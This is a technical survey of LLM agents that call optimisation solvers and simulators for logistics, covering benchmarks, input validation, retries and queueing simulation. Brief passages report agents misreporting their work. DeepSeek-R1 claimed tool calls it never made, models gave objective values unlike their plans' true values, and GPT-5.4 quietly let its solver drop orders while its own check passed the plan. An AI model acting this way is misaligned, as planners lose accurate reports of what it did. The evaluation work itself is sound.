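Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called LogiOR to test their ORThought system on logistics. Three experts spent two months collecting 92 problems from solver test sets, textbooks, research papers and real applications. The problems include routing, scheduling, packing, depot location and network flow. For each problem, one expert wrote the formulation and Gurobi code and recorded the optimal value, and the other two reviewed them.

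LogiOR's problems are larger than those in most earlier benchmarks but still small for logistics. Its largest size class, "medium", starts at 25 variables, 40 constraints or 80 non-zero coefficients. The two-depot case, with six variables, would count as "small".

With GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from April 2025, ORThought solved 46.0% of LogiOR's problems, compared with 33.3% for a simple prompt. It solved 88.9% of the packing problems but only 21.4% of the routing problems, although there were only 14 of those. Across LogiOR and three other benchmarks, its success rate fell from 85.4% on the smallest problems to 43.4% on medium-sized ones.

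The model most often made mistakes in the constraints, and it wrote a needed constraint incorrectly more often than it left one out. This makes a quick review less useful, because a planner who checks for a delivery-window constraint will find one even if it is wrong.

ORThought's second agent tried to repair code that crashed, which happened on 31 problems. After repair, the code ran on 25 of them but gave the right answer on only 11. Some of the other 14 runs may have ended as infeasible, which an agent can see. The rest gave wrong answers with no visible sign of failure. Yang and colleagues deliberately limited repairs to failed runs, and they acknowledge that a wrong formulation goes unchecked if its code runs. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) notes that other systems' debugging steps also typically start only when the code fails.

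*Large Language Models as Optimizers*, a survey from June 2026, attributes only 21–31% of failures to pure coding errors, so feeding error messages back to the model can't help with most failures. It also cites a test on problems that combine several requirements, in which DeepSeek-V3.2's programs gave a feasible result 91.1% of the time but had a correct formulation only 0.5% of the time.

Zhang's breakdown of DeepSeek-R1's errors seems to suggest the opposite. He classed 65.7% as attribute errors (the code uses a command that doesn't exist), 31.5% as logical errors and 2.8% as syntax errors. A typical attribute error was `model.update()`, which is in Gurobi's Python library but not in that of COPT, the solver he used. So the model still used commands from a more familiar solver even though the solver was fixed in advance.

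He defines logical errors as those that let the code run but give a wrong result, yet his examples would stop the program. In one, the code reads `y.y` when the value is stored in `y.x`, and the most frequent "logical" error is an exception raised by COPT. His percentages therefore mostly describe failures that anyone running the code would see, and don't contradict the survey.

### The case against elaborate teams of agents

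Yang and colleagues object to agents that divide the work among themselves, and they tested this objection by comparing ORThought with Chain-of-Experts, in which a conductor agent calls on specialists in whatever order it chooses. Chain-of-Experts used around 50,000 tokens of prompt text per problem and solved 34.8% of LogiOR, barely more than the simple prompt. Its agents sometimes wrote code before any of them had formulated the problem. OptiMUS, whose manager agent also decides who works next, scored 69.4% on the NLP4LP benchmark, below the simple prompt's 72.7%.

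This comparison is a little unfair to OptiMUS, which needs a more capable model than GPT-4.1-nano. GPT-4.1-nano couldn't produce the structured record that OptiMUS starts from, so Yang and colleagues tested OptiMUS on only one benchmark, with records prepared in advance. ORThought's advantage over the simple prompt also shrank from 15.9 percentage points on GPT-4.1-nano to about three on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Yang and colleagues suggest that such a model already breaks problems down by itself.

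Zhang had one copy of DeepSeek-R1 write the mathematics and another turn it into code. Accuracy fell on all four of his benchmarks, from 37.0% to zero on IndustryOR. The second copy received only the finished mathematics, without the reasoning behind it, so it couldn't easily spot a mistake by the first. But he tested on random 10% samples, ten problems at a time for IndustryOR, and the score of zero may be due to a fault in the set-up. Together, these results are a good reason to try a simple design first, but they don't show that a team of agents running on current models would do worse.

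### Misread data and misreported results

Some mistakes come from misreading figures that the request states clearly. In *ConstraintBench*, Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (February 2026) tested for these by giving six models 200 complete planning problems and asking for a plan without using a solver. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, satisfied every constraint in 65.0% of the tasks. Much of what they measured is the models' ability to search for a plan, which a solver would otherwise do, and they don't recommend planning without a solver in practice.

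The individual violations are more informative about what might go wrong in a tool call. In packing tasks, models often assigned items to bins that didn't exist, such as "b2-1". In routing tasks, they built routes that ignored delivery windows. In project planning, all six models gave activities too little time on nearly every task, which produced 1,412 violations.

Models from three companies all made the same mistake, perhaps partly because of the task's wording. The answer had to give each activity's start and finish periods. An activity that takes three periods and starts in period 1 finishes in period 3 or period 4, depending on whether the finish period counts as working time. A scheduling tool can lead to the same mistake, since it would accept either number.

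The models also gave objective values that differed from the actual values of their plans in 20 to 34 of the 200 tasks, depending on the model. GPT-5.2-pro once gave 2.3 times the true value for a correct assignment. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes gave investment returns as percentages where the task called for fractions.

An agent with a solver can copy the cost from the solver's result, so it should make this mistake less often. It still has to do arithmetic when a planner asks for the cost per pallet or the difference between two plans. The harness can insert the solver's figures directly into the reply, and the agent can use a program for the remaining calculations.

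### What tool-calling benchmarks measure

General benchmarks, such as the well-known Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, test whether a model can call tools correctly, mostly outside logistics. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) uses 309 of the leaderboard's entries and counts an entry as correct only if the model makes every required call with the right arguments. This is a sensible standard for a finished job, but it doesn't distinguish between choosing the wrong tool and giving the right tool a wrong value.

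In *Agent Seer*, Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna (2026) score the choice of tool, the order of calls and the arguments separately. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite write realistic requests for seven MCP servers, along with the calls that should answer them. Other models then judged the calls. Wrong argument values were the most common fault, four to five times as frequent as the next. Calls to tools with more parameters also scored lower. Calls to Git, whose tools average 11.2 parameters, scored 0.857 out of 1, while calls to the Redis database, whose tools average 2.1, scored 0.966.

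These scores are for test scenarios that a model wrote, so they aren't failure rates for agents in real use. The correlation with the number of parameters is also fairly weak for individual tools (-0.29). Still, a solver tool may have dozens of settings and a table of freight rates with thousands of entries, any of which could be wrong.

Partial credit can hide how much one wrong value matters. *MCP-Bench* (2025) also assesses tool choice and parameters separately, and converts the share of defects into a score. A defect rate of up to 10% earns a 9 or 10 out of 10. If a judge counted each of the 11 figures in the two-depot call, one wrong figure would give a defect rate of 9%, and the call would score 9 or 10 even if that figure left a store without stock.

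*MCPToolBench++* (2025) scores models on whether their tool calls are well formed and on what happens when the calls run. The two scores don't always rank the models in the same order, partly because some tools fail more often than others that offer similar services. An agent choosing among three routing solvers could have the same problem.

The requests in such tests are often clearer than a planner's. In *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026), a test of very small models, every prompt names the tool and states every value. Single calls are also easier than conversations. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a model can score almost perfectly on the leaderboard's simpler categories and still fail the multi-turn ones. The paper also uses ToolSandbox, which includes impossible tasks where the model should ask a question before acting. Those tasks are closer to the situation where a planner hasn't said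 whether part deliveries are acceptable.

An agent that scores well on these benchmarks will rarely send a solver a malformed call. The score is little evidence that the values in the call are correct, for example that depot B holds 40 pallets, because the tests include no warehouse records that might differ from the request.

A model may not use a tool even when it would help. Zhang gave DeepSeek-R1 a tool for looking up COPT's commands, which should have prevented most of its attribute errors. Accuracy fell on three of the four benchmarks, most sharply on easy linear programs, from 72.1% to 35.9%. The model seldom called the tool, and sometimes claimed to have called it when it hadn't. DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, and newer models may be more reliable. A model's claim to have called a tool is easy to check because the harness records every call.

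### What schemas, validation and retries fix

A strict input schema removes the simplest mistakes before the solver starts. For the stock figures in plan_shipments it could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "A": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0},
    "B": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0}
  },
  "required": ["A", "B"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The harness can then reject a call that omits a depot, includes a nonexistent depot C, or gives a stock level as text or as a negative number. The last setting is easy to forget, but without it the schema allows extra fields, which a tool may ignore without reporting them.

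Validation can also compare fields with one another or with the company's records. A few lines of code can test whether every store has a freight rate from each depot, whether total stock covers total orders and whether the time limit is plausible. Comparing the rates with last month's would expose the ones in cents, and checking the list of stores against the order system would show that store 3 is missing. The agent then gets a message identifying the field to correct before any solver time is used.

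A schema gives less protection when the agent writes its own formulation, because it may require only a piece of text. *ORPilot* (2026), a tool for supply-chain problems, puts a structured description between the language model and the solver code. Ordinary software turns this description into code for whichever solver the user has, without calling the language model again. This removes one way for the code to end up different from the mathematics, but a wrong constraint in the description still ends up in the program.

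The harness can let the agent retry the remaining failures a limited number of times. In *CAX-Agent*, Lin, Hai and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of retries in engineering simulation. Their agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes scripts for MAPDL, a program that calculates how parts bend, vibrate or heat up. They ran 50 simple tasks three times under each of three policies.

| Policy after a failed run | Tasks completed | Average human rating (out of 4) |
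|---|---|---|
| Stop | 69.3% | 2.74 |
| Apply fixed repair rules and run once more | 77.3% | 3.17 |
| Let the model read the error log and rewrite the script, with up to three forced retries | 92.7% | 3.59 |

The harness, not the model, enforces the limit on retries. This is also useful in logistics, because an agent with no limit might keep loosening constraints until the solver returns an answer.

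A task counted as completed if the program produced at least one image of the results, even if the results were wrong. The human ratings are better evidence because the raters checked the images for mistakes. Their scores rose along with completion, so the model's repairs did more than make scripts run. The improvement from fixed rules was too small to rule out chance. One of those rules doubles the size of the elements into which MAPDL divides a part, which can get a failed script to run but usually makes the answer less precise. A rule that widened delivery windows whenever a routing solver found no plan would do similar damage.

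Lin and colleagues tested only the part of the harness that responds to failures, so their experiment doesn't show how much the other parts contribute. The argument for schemas and validation therefore depends on the kinds of mistake that schemas and validation exclude by design. The tasks were also simple, and the agent used only one simulator.

### Valid values in the wrong place

The swapped capacities get past all three defences. Both are non-negative whole numbers, and they still total 70, which is enough for the orders. The solver finds a plan, so nothing triggers a retry. A tool that reads the stock figures from the company's database would prevent the swap.

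Some figures exist only in the planner's message. For these, *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) has the model list each number with its role and type in a table before it formulates anything. An entry for the two-depot case might be "30, stock at depot A, pallets". A program can compare the entries with the values that reach the solver. Because the table is short, the harness can also have the model write it several times and take a vote, which should remove an occasional swap. Voting won't help if the message is easy to misread, because the model will probably make the same mistake each time.

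Leaving out an argument can be as harmful as getting one wrong. Suppose the tool plan_shipments has an optional date argument that defaults to today. A planner asks about tomorrow's deliveries, the agent omits the date, and the tool loads today's stock. The call is valid and the figures come straight from the database, but they are for the wrong day.

An input may also have two defensible values. Suppose the planner writes that depot B has 40 pallets, ten of them reserved. If they are reserved for these three stores, B can supply 40 and the best plan costs 260. If they are reserved for another customer, B can supply only 30, and the best plan is the 280 one that the swapped capacities produced by mistake. The agent has to ask whom the reservation is for, because the 260 plan would ship the ten reserved pallets even if they were promised to another customer.

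## Combining optimisation with simulation

An agent can pass a solver the right figures and still get a bad plan if those figures are averages. Suppose trucks arrive at a warehouse around the clock, one every 60 minutes on average, and take 50 minutes on average to unload. The agent asks the solver for the smallest number of docks that can handle them. Twenty-four trucks a day need 20 hours of unloading and one dock is available for 24, so the solver returns one dock and the status "optimal". If every truck came exactly on the hour and took exactly 50 minutes, no truck would have to wait.

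Real trucks bunch together, and some loads take far longer than others. Analysts often start by assuming that the gaps between arrivals and the unloading times both follow an exponential distribution, in which most times are shorter than the average and a few are much longer. Queueing theory then gives the mean wait. In these formulas, u is the share of the time that the docks are busy:

```
one dock:   u = 50 / 60     mean wait = 50 × u / (1 - u)    = 250 minutes
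two docks:  u = 50 / 120    mean wait = 50 × u² / (1 - u²)  = 10.5 minutes
```

With one dock, the trucks would wait a total of 100 hours a day, and about one in nine would wait more than ten hours. A second dock would cut the total to about four hours a day. A queue forms even though the single dock has four spare hours a day, because the dock can't use an idle hour in the morning to unload a truck that arrives in the afternoon.

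The choice of distribution also matters. If every truck took exactly 50 minutes to unload and only the arrivals were random, the mean wait at one dock would be 125 minutes. An agent that assumes a distribution without checking the unloading records could easily get the mean wait wrong by a factor of two.

Such formulas exist only for fairly simple queues. A discrete-event simulator can also handle shift changes, priorities and a forklift shared by two docks. But it only tests the plan it is given, so a person or another program has to propose the second dock.

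### Three ways to order the tools

The simplest sequence is to optimise first and then simulate the result. After the simulation showed the 250-minute wait, the agent would require at least two docks and solve again. This needs few simulations, but it depends on the solver producing a plan worth testing. A solver that assumes fixed times treats spare capacity as waste, so its first several plans may all have too little.

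An agent can also simulate first, to estimate figures that the solver needs. For example, a routing solver needs the time each truck will spend at the warehouse, which a simulator would estimate at about 300 minutes with one dock and 60 with two. However, the wait depends on the routes that the solver then produces. With one dock, the mean wait falls to 100 minutes if the routes bring a truck every 75 minutes instead of every 60, and rises to 500 if they bring one every 55. The agent therefore has to simulate the new routes and repeat both steps until the figures settle, though they may not.

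Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, measured the benefit of estimating inputs in this way. They simulated automated vehicles serving three machines through narrow aisles. With two vehicles and constant travel times, a fast simulator showed parts taking 787 seconds on average to get through. A physical simulation, in which the vehicles could block one another, gave 983 seconds but was far too slow for routine use, at about 190 seconds of computing per simulated hour. When they used the physical simulation to recalibrate the fast simulator's travel times, the fast simulator gave 986 seconds and needed only about a millisecond of computing per simulated hour.

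In the third sequence, simulation runs inside the search, so randomness affects which plans the search keeps. Researchers call a metaheuristic that works this way a simheuristic. The drawback is the amount of computing. Testing 10,000 candidate plans with 1,000 simulations each takes ten million simulations, so a simheuristic usually runs only a few simulations on most candidates and many on the best few.

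### Replications, seeds, warm-up and confidence intervals

A single run shows only one possible history of the dock. If each run covers 100 days, or about 2,400 trucks, the average wait varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 67 minutes, so a result of 150 or 350 minutes would not be unusual. Analysts therefore average the results of several replications, which are runs of the same plan with different random numbers.

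If a new forklift shortened every unloading time by 2%, the long-run mean wait would fall from 250 minutes to 218. An agent that compared the old and new forklifts using one independent 100-day simulation run for each would rank them in the wrong order about one time in three.

A formula generates the random numbers from a chosen starting number, the seed, so the same seed reproduces the same run. The agent can therefore compare the two forklifts much more fairly by giving both the same trucks at the same times, with the same loads, a technique called common random numbers. No truck then waits longer with the new forklift, so even a single run of each is enough to rank them correctly.

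Running two plans with the same seed doesn't always give them the same random events. In a program that draws all its random numbers from one sequence, adding a second dock can change which number goes to which truck. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira's simulator, SimuLean, gives each part of the model its own sequence, so adding an unrelated part leaves the other draws unchanged. If an agent runs one plan ten times with the same seed, it gets ten identical answers, which may look like perfect agreement. If it compares thousands of plans on the same few seeds, the best-scoring plan may only suit those seeds, so the agent should test it again on new ones.

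The warm-up is the early part of a run, which analysts discard when they want a long-run average. Simulators usually start with an empty yard, so the first trucks have little or no queue ahead of them. At the single dock, the first 12 trucks wait about 68 minutes on average, far less than the long-run average of 250. An agent that simulated a round-the-clock terminal one day at a time, without a warm-up, would badly underestimate the wait. But if the dock opens empty each morning and receives 12 trucks, 68 minutes is the correct average, and the agent should keep the early trucks in the data.

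A confidence interval shows how much the random variation between runs could have moved the average. For n replications whose averages have a standard deviation of s, the usual 95% interval is

```
mean ± t × s / √n
```

where t is about 2.1 for 20 replications. With s at 67 minutes, 20 runs of 100 days give an interval of about ±31 minutes, and halving it takes about four times as many runs. An agent might instead make one run and treat its 2,400 trucks as independent observations. But a truck that waits a long time usually has others waiting behind it, so the waits are strongly related. The agent would report ±12 minutes when the correct figure for that run is about ±130.

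Even a correctly computed confidence interval accounts only for random variation. If the agent entered the unloading time in the wrong unit, more replications would narrow the interval around the wrong answer.

### From Seattle to Orlando in 36 hours

*Towards the Autonomous Optimization of Urban Logistics* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, June 2025) describes a system that gives language models access to both solvers and simulators through MCP. The team, led by Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, built it for freight operators and city planners who don't know how to use such tools.

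A request passes through five steps. A chatbot built on fine-tuned versions of LLaMA 3.3 and Gemma 3 turns the planner's message into a structured description. The system searches a knowledge base of research papers and software manuals for methods that researchers have used on similar problems. A language model checks which tools for those methods it can reach and writes a workflow with the data and settings for each. The system then calls the tools through their MCP servers. These tools include Gurobi for optimisation, AnyLogic for simulation and a source of American freight data. Finally, a language model explains the result in plain words and a map server draws the route.

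Choosing tools by what appears in the literature can favour popular methods over better ones, as seems to have happened in Mashak and Schrum's tests.

The main demonstration was a request to move 250 containers from Seattle to Orlando within 36 hours. Gurobi found a route through a 14-node network in 0.06 seconds, using trucks for the first two legs and trains for the next three. The route cost $75,668.53, including $29,371.77 in greenhouse-gas tax. The chatbot told the user that the optimisation model had confirmed that the route met the deadline.

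This is hard to believe. The two cities are about 4,100 km apart in a straight line, so the containers would have to average 114 km/h for 36 hours without stopping, even to transfer from truck to train. American freight trains don't normally run that fast. Either the formulation omitted the deadline or its travel times were wrong. A simulation of the journey with realistic speeds and transfer times would probably have exposed the problem, but Xu and colleagues present no simulator output for this request.

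The whole process took under 15 seconds, including the map, and response times stayed below three seconds with up to 50 simultaneous optimisation requests. The evaluation didn't measure how often the system interpreted requests correctly, chose a suitable tool or passed it the right values, and it didn't compare the system's plans with an expert's. The demonstration therefore shows that language models can connect these tools, but it provides no evidence that the resulting plans are reliable.

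### Narrowing the choice before simulating

Korth, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) used a quick calculation to decide which plans to simulate for two factories that make car parts. Their paper, *LLM-supported Usage of Simulation and Optimization in Production Planning and Control*, appeared in *Simulation Notes Europe* in September. Each worker in the factories looks after several machines, and the planner has to decide which products to run together so that neither workers nor machines stand idle.

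The agent used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024. It assigned the planner's question to one of a fixed set of categories and queried a database for suitable experiments. It also helped experts write a Python script that estimates waiting time. For each machine, the script compares the time it runs by itself with the time the worker needs for the others:

```
waiting = |machine's running time - worker's time on the other machines|
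```

If a machine runs for ten minutes and the other machines need seven minutes of the worker's time, the worker waits three minutes. If they need 12 minutes, the machine waits two minutes. The script adds up these waiting times for each combination of products and ranks the combinations by the total.

Grouping products with identical times reduced the 2,685,617,610 combinations for one factory to 85,140. The script's calculation narrowed these to 52, which Korth and colleagues simulated in Siemens's Plant Simulation with different random seeds and production plans. The simulations also gave measures that the script couldn't calculate, such as throughput times.

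This saves a great deal of computing, but because the calculation uses fixed times, it can rule out the best plans. At the warehouse, it would predict no waiting with either one dock or two. If it then ranked the cheaper one-dock plan higher, the agent would never simulate the two-dock plan. An agent can guard against this by also simulating some plans that the calculation ranks low, especially those with spare capacity. Korth and colleagues don't report how any of the discarded combinations performed in simulation.

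They also give no success rate for the agent and say language models can't yet define and generate simulation experiments on their own. That conclusion was fair for Llama 3.1, but newer models have done much of this work.

### A language model inside the search

*Agentic Simheuristic* (Peyman and Ahsini, Winter Simulation Conference 2025) uses a language model to control a simheuristic for the team orienteering problem. In this problem, a few vehicles don't have enough time to visit every location, so the planner must choose the stops that bring the highest total reward. Travel times are random, so a route that just fits the time limit on average will often exceed it.

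The search is limited to 60 seconds. A first heuristic builds many different sets of routes and tests promising ones with 100 simulations each. An ordinary program removes candidates that visit nearly the same places as one already selected. The language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then picks up to three of the remaining candidates and decides how to divide the rest of the time between them. A second heuristic repeatedly alters and repairs each one. The finalists get 1,000 simulations each.

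The table shows the average rewards on 20 benchmark problems. The comparison method uses only the first heuristic.

| | Promised with fixed travel times | Same routes with random times | Best routes found for random times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 756.1 | 705.5 | 711.5 |
| First heuristic only | 685.5 | 643.7 | 647.4 |

The full system earned about 10% more than the first heuristic when travel times were random. Peyman and Ahsini credit this gain to both the second heuristic and the language model's coordination, but they didn't test the two heuristics together without the model. A few lines of ordinary code could make nearly all the same choices as the model. In 91% of cases it received no more than three candidates and kept them all, and in the rest it kept the three with the highest rewards. It divided the time equally in 94% of runs.

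On these problems, simulation corrected the predicted reward more than it improved the routes. With fixed travel times, the full system predicted a reward of 756.1, but the same routes earned only 705.5, about 7% less, when times varied. Selecting routes by their simulated reward raised this to 711.5, a gain of less than 1%. At the docks, by contrast, simulation changes the decision itself.

### When the agent writes the simulator

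*Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems* (Kumar, Peng and colleagues, 2025), presented at the same conference, compared how models handle randomness in written problems and in code. Human graders gave o1 and o3-mini about 95 out of 100 on eight modelling problems from Columbia Business School's doctoral qualifying exams, where the pass mark is 60. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 85.

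They then gave five models descriptions of six problems from SimOpt, a library for testing methods that optimise with a simulator. Each model had to write both the simulator and the search. Claude did best, finding near-optimal solutions to five of the six, so the exam scores didn't predict the ranking. GPT-4o failed on a textbook problem about how much stock to order for one day, and o1 sometimes produced no numerical answer.

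In one inventory problem, a company can reorder from a cheap, slow supplier or an expensive, fast one. GPT-4o and o1 both wrote simulators that mishandled arriving orders, unfilled demand and stock in transit, and gave absurd costs. On a problem about an iron mine, all five models built different simulators, so their reported profits weren't comparable. An agent can appear to have a better plan just because its simulator overstates profit. Running every plan in SimOpt's own simulator would have made the results comparable, and a company with a trusted simulator can do the same with its agent's plans.

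These were models from 2024 and early 2025. Tests that Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira published in November 2026 show considerable progress. Claude Opus 5.5, working through SimuLean's commands, built valid models in 93 of 108 attempts on 18 manufacturing tasks. The typical valid model took about two minutes. The two researchers, who know the simulator well, needed 12 to 14.5 minutes to build a model by hand for each of two tasks. A 2025 panel of simulation researchers had expected AI to need one to two decades before it could build a simulation model and run the experiments to answer a question.

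The tasks ranged from a single machine to real production lines. A model counted as valid only if, over 100 replications, its throughput and utilisation were within 5% of a reference model's and its queue lengths and waits were within 15%. Opus and Claude Sonnet 5.5 together failed in 36 of 243 attempts. Six of those attempts ran out of their token allowance, and the other 30 were silent errors.

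In half of the silent errors, the agent stopped the machines for a break but not the worker, so a worker whose job was only paused still counted as busy. Nine came from a request stating that demand had doubled, when the starting model already included the increase. The agents doubled it again in all nine attempts at that task. Two other agents read minutes as hours. They still found the best allocation of buffer space, but their throughput figure was 60 times too low. None of the agents asked questions about the requests.

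On six of the tasks, Opus also wrote simulators from scratch with SimPy, a Python library. All 18 SimPy attempts were valid, compared with 15 of 18 through SimuLean, and they used about a thirtieth of the tokens. All three SimuLean failures came from the mistake with the worker's break. The SimPy instructions happened to define busy time in a way that nearly ruled this mistake out, so the difference in validity is only weak evidence that SimPy is more reliable.

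In *Automated Generation of Simulation Models for Production and Logistics Processes*, Krämer and Heger (2026) split the work of building and validating a simulator among several agents. *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) uses language models to build simulators within a formal scheme for events and states, which makes the simulators easier to inspect than free-form programs.

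Using an existing simulator to reach a stated target may be easier than building one. In *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (2026), seven language models each had three sessions with a simulator of physical particles and reached all their targets in 20 of the 21 sessions. That result doesn't carry over to a warehouse whose simulator might be wrong, because reaching a target in a wrong simulator doesn't show that the real warehouse would reach it.

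### One agent and a whole workshop

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira also gave Opus a realistically sized task that combined simulation with optimisation. The agent had to rebuild a published model of a workshop that welds steel foundations for offshore wind turbines. The workshop has 13 operators, a robot, four cranes and two rail carts. The agent then had to run experiments and find the smallest number of workstations and operators that could finish one foundation per working week.

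In one run, the agent used common random numbers to compare staffing levels. With two inspection teams, each foundation took 5.14 working days. A third team cut this to 4.88 days, but a fourth saved only about 0.02 days more. The agent then ran a genetic algorithm with five replications per candidate and found a design with 20 workstations and operators instead of 24. Over 20 replications, this design took 4.887 ± 0.018 days. It therefore seemed to meet the five-day target comfortably.

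The simulator had an error that the agent couldn't have known about. Opus had also built three SimPy models of the workshop, which agreed with one another but were about 6% slower than the published one. This discrepancy led the researchers to discover that one job occupied the wrong crane in the experts' original model. The agent's instructions had repeated that error.

Correcting it raised the original model's result from 4.836 ± 0.008 days to 4.98 ± 0.06. Nine new models that Opus built from corrected instructions all came within 0.4% of the corrected result. The optimisation had worked as intended, but on a model that misrepresented the workshop. With the correction, even the full design with 24 workstations and operators met the weekly target in only about half of the replications, so the smaller design probably had much less slack than it had seemed to.

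With the first instructions, a SimPy run took about 14 minutes and cost about $2, while a SimuLean run took roughly 100 minutes and cost about $39. For the extra money, SimuLean produced a three-dimensional model that an engineer can watch and question. At SimPy's price, a company could have an agent build a second model independently and investigate any disagreement between the two before acting on either.

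### Choosing between a solver and a simulator

Researchers have hardly tested whether an agent can correctly choose a solver, a simulator or both for a given problem. In most of the experiments above, people made that choice beforehand. Kumar and colleagues chose problems that required simulation, and Peyman and Ahsini fixed the order of the steps. Xu and colleagues let their system choose but didn't score its choices. ORAgentBench, a benchmark for operations-research agents, excludes simulation tasks.

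Korth, Benfer and Lanza (2026), in *Multi-agentic production planning utilising simulation and optimisation*, combined optimisation and simulation tools in a system that turns informal requests into production plans. They ran seven tasks 20 times each with data from one automotive supplier. But the system follows a set workflow, so these tests don't show whether an agent would choose the right sequence of steps by itself.

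*COOPA* (2026) illustrates how the choice could go wrong. Its dispatcher must immediately pass each problem to one of four agents. Three handle mathematical programs, discrete problems such as routing, and metaheuristic search, while the fourth handles simulation, custom algorithms and general scripting. The dispatcher's core instructions don't mention random arrivals or durations. A planner's request for the smallest number of docks looks like a mathematical program and may never mention simulation, so the dispatcher could choose the mathematical programming agent even when random arrivals call for simulation.

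A useful test would give the agent two requests with the same averages but different variability. In the first, trucks have booked slots and standard loads, so an optimisation solver is enough. In the second, trucks arrive unannounced. The score would depend on whether the agent simulates the second case, and whether it asks about arrivals when a request doesn't mention them.

A harness can require a simulation in some cases instead of leaving the choice to the agent. For example, it could require one for any plan that keeps a dock, crane or driver busy more than 70% of the time, with the random times drawn from past records. The one-dock plan, at 83%, would then be simulated before the planner saw it.

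## How often agents deliver a usable plan

To deliver a usable plan, an agent has to read the company's files correctly, notice what they leave out, find a formulation that fits, solve it well in the time available and save the result in a form that the warehouse can follow. Tests of single steps can't measure how often an agent does all of this in one attempt, so several research groups built benchmarks in 2026 that start from business files and judge the agent's final output. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (2026), for example, covers the steps from a business requirement to a formulation, an algorithm and a written report.

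Three other benchmarks, ORAgentBench, OR-License and OR-Space, each have detailed results for 11 to 20 models. The best scores on them range from 36% to 94%, and much of that range comes from differences in the tasks and in what counts as success.

### 107 tasks and a hidden verifier

Li, Cai and colleagues gave agents 107 planning tasks in *ORAgentBench* (June 2026). Nearly half come from research papers and application studies, about a quarter from IndustryOR, and the rest from real operations and public datasets. Each task is a folder with a written brief, several data files and a description of the required output. The agent works without internet access and has 45 minutes to study the files, write a formulation and try out code. Its program then has five minutes to produce the plan. In eight tasks, new events arrive part-way through and the agent has to replan without changing decisions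 already fixed.

A verifier, which is a separate program that the agent never sees, then checks the plan against the hard constraints and recalculates its objective value. A feasible plan must also be good enough to pass. When the aim is to minimise cost, its quality is

```
quality = 0.5 × (1 + (reference - plan) / (reference - bound))
```

Here "plan" is the plan's cost, "reference" is the cost of a plan that Li and colleagues have verified, and "bound" is a cost no plan can beat. The score is kept between 0 and 1. A plan that matches the reference scores 0.5, and a plan must score more than 0.4 to pass. If the reference costs 1,000 and the bound is 950, a plan costing 1,010 scores exactly 0.4 and fails, although it costs only 1% more than the reference. When the reference is practically optimal, the verifier applies a small tolerance instead.

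The best agent was GPT-5.4 running in Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding agents. It passed 35.51% of all tasks and 20.59% of the hard ones. Converted to numbers of tasks, its results were:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Feasible plans | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 22 | 15 |
| Medium | 41 | 28 | 16 |
| Hard | 34 | 11 | 7 |
| All | 107 | 61 | 38 |

GPT-5.4 produced no feasible plan for 46 tasks, and 23 of its feasible plans were too poor to pass. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 37 tasks, and the weakest of the 14 models passed 15. Nearly all the models ran only once, so a one-task difference between models is not meaningful. Agents that ran longer or cost more didn't reliably do better.

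### Rules that the agents missed

Li and colleagues attribute 54.8% of the failures to modelling, where the agent typically left out an operational rule or encoded it wrongly. In other failed runs, the formulation was too large to solve in time, or the agent settled for a mediocre plan or ran out of time before saving a working one.

One of GPT-5.4's failures was on an easy task, planning orders for a group of 3D printers. The plan had to supply at least a minimum share of the quantity requested in every order. GPT-5.4 added a variable that let the solver reject orders, and the resulting plan left out three of the 20. Its reported profit was 12,306, compared with 11,688 for a valid plan from DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a manager comparing the two would probably have chosen the invalid one. GPT-5.4 also wrote its own check, but the plan passed because the check contained the same misreading.

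When Claude Opus 4.6 scheduled operations in a hospital, it limited how many times a day each piece of equipment could be used but not how many operations could use it at once. Its plan started two operations in different rooms at the same minute, although both needed the hospital's only robotic scope. A dock schedule with the same mistake could limit a forklift's daily jobs but still send the forklift to two trucks at once.

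An agent can misread the objective and still produce a feasible plan. Qwen3.6 Plus chose cycle paths for a city but misunderstood how a longer journey reduces a resident's access to jobs and services. It reported a score of about 300.7 million. The verifier calculated 204.9 million, which was 5.4% below the reference, and the plan received a quality of zero.

Transport was among the hardest of the eight groups of tasks, while software and telecommunications were much easier. Li and colleagues think the structure of the problems explains this better than their subject matter does. Plans are fragile when one decision limits the next, which is normal in transport because a truck can only start its second trip where the first one ended.

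### Written guidance from experts

Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with no guidance, with four general guides to modelling and repair, and with nine expert-written guides on subjects such as routing, network flow and diagnosing failures. The headline result of 38 passes came from the run with the general guides. GPT-5.4 passed more tasks, 42, with no guidance.

With the experts' guides, agents passed 8 tasks they had failed without guidance and failed 12 they had passed. The pass rates printed for this condition don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks, so these counts are the safer figures. On hard tasks, the number of feasible plans rose from 8 without guidance to 11 with the general guides and 12 with the experts' guides. Each condition was run only once, so all of these differences could be due to chance.

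On the eight tasks where the agent did better with guidance, it ran about 13 more commands than it had without guidance, so it seems to have used the advice to diagnose problems and search further. On the twelve where it did worse, it ran fewer than two more. In the cycling task, for example, a guide led it to a standard network-flow formulation, but it gave the solver only about a minute. It then fell back on a heuristic and lost 18.6% of the objective value, although the run without guidance had found the optimum.

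The agent also used the guides unevenly. It opened the general workflow guide in 105 tasks but a specialised guide in only 35, and it never opened the constraint programming guide. Experts who write guides for an agent should therefore check whether it reads them on the relevant tasks.

### Paid projects with a client to ask

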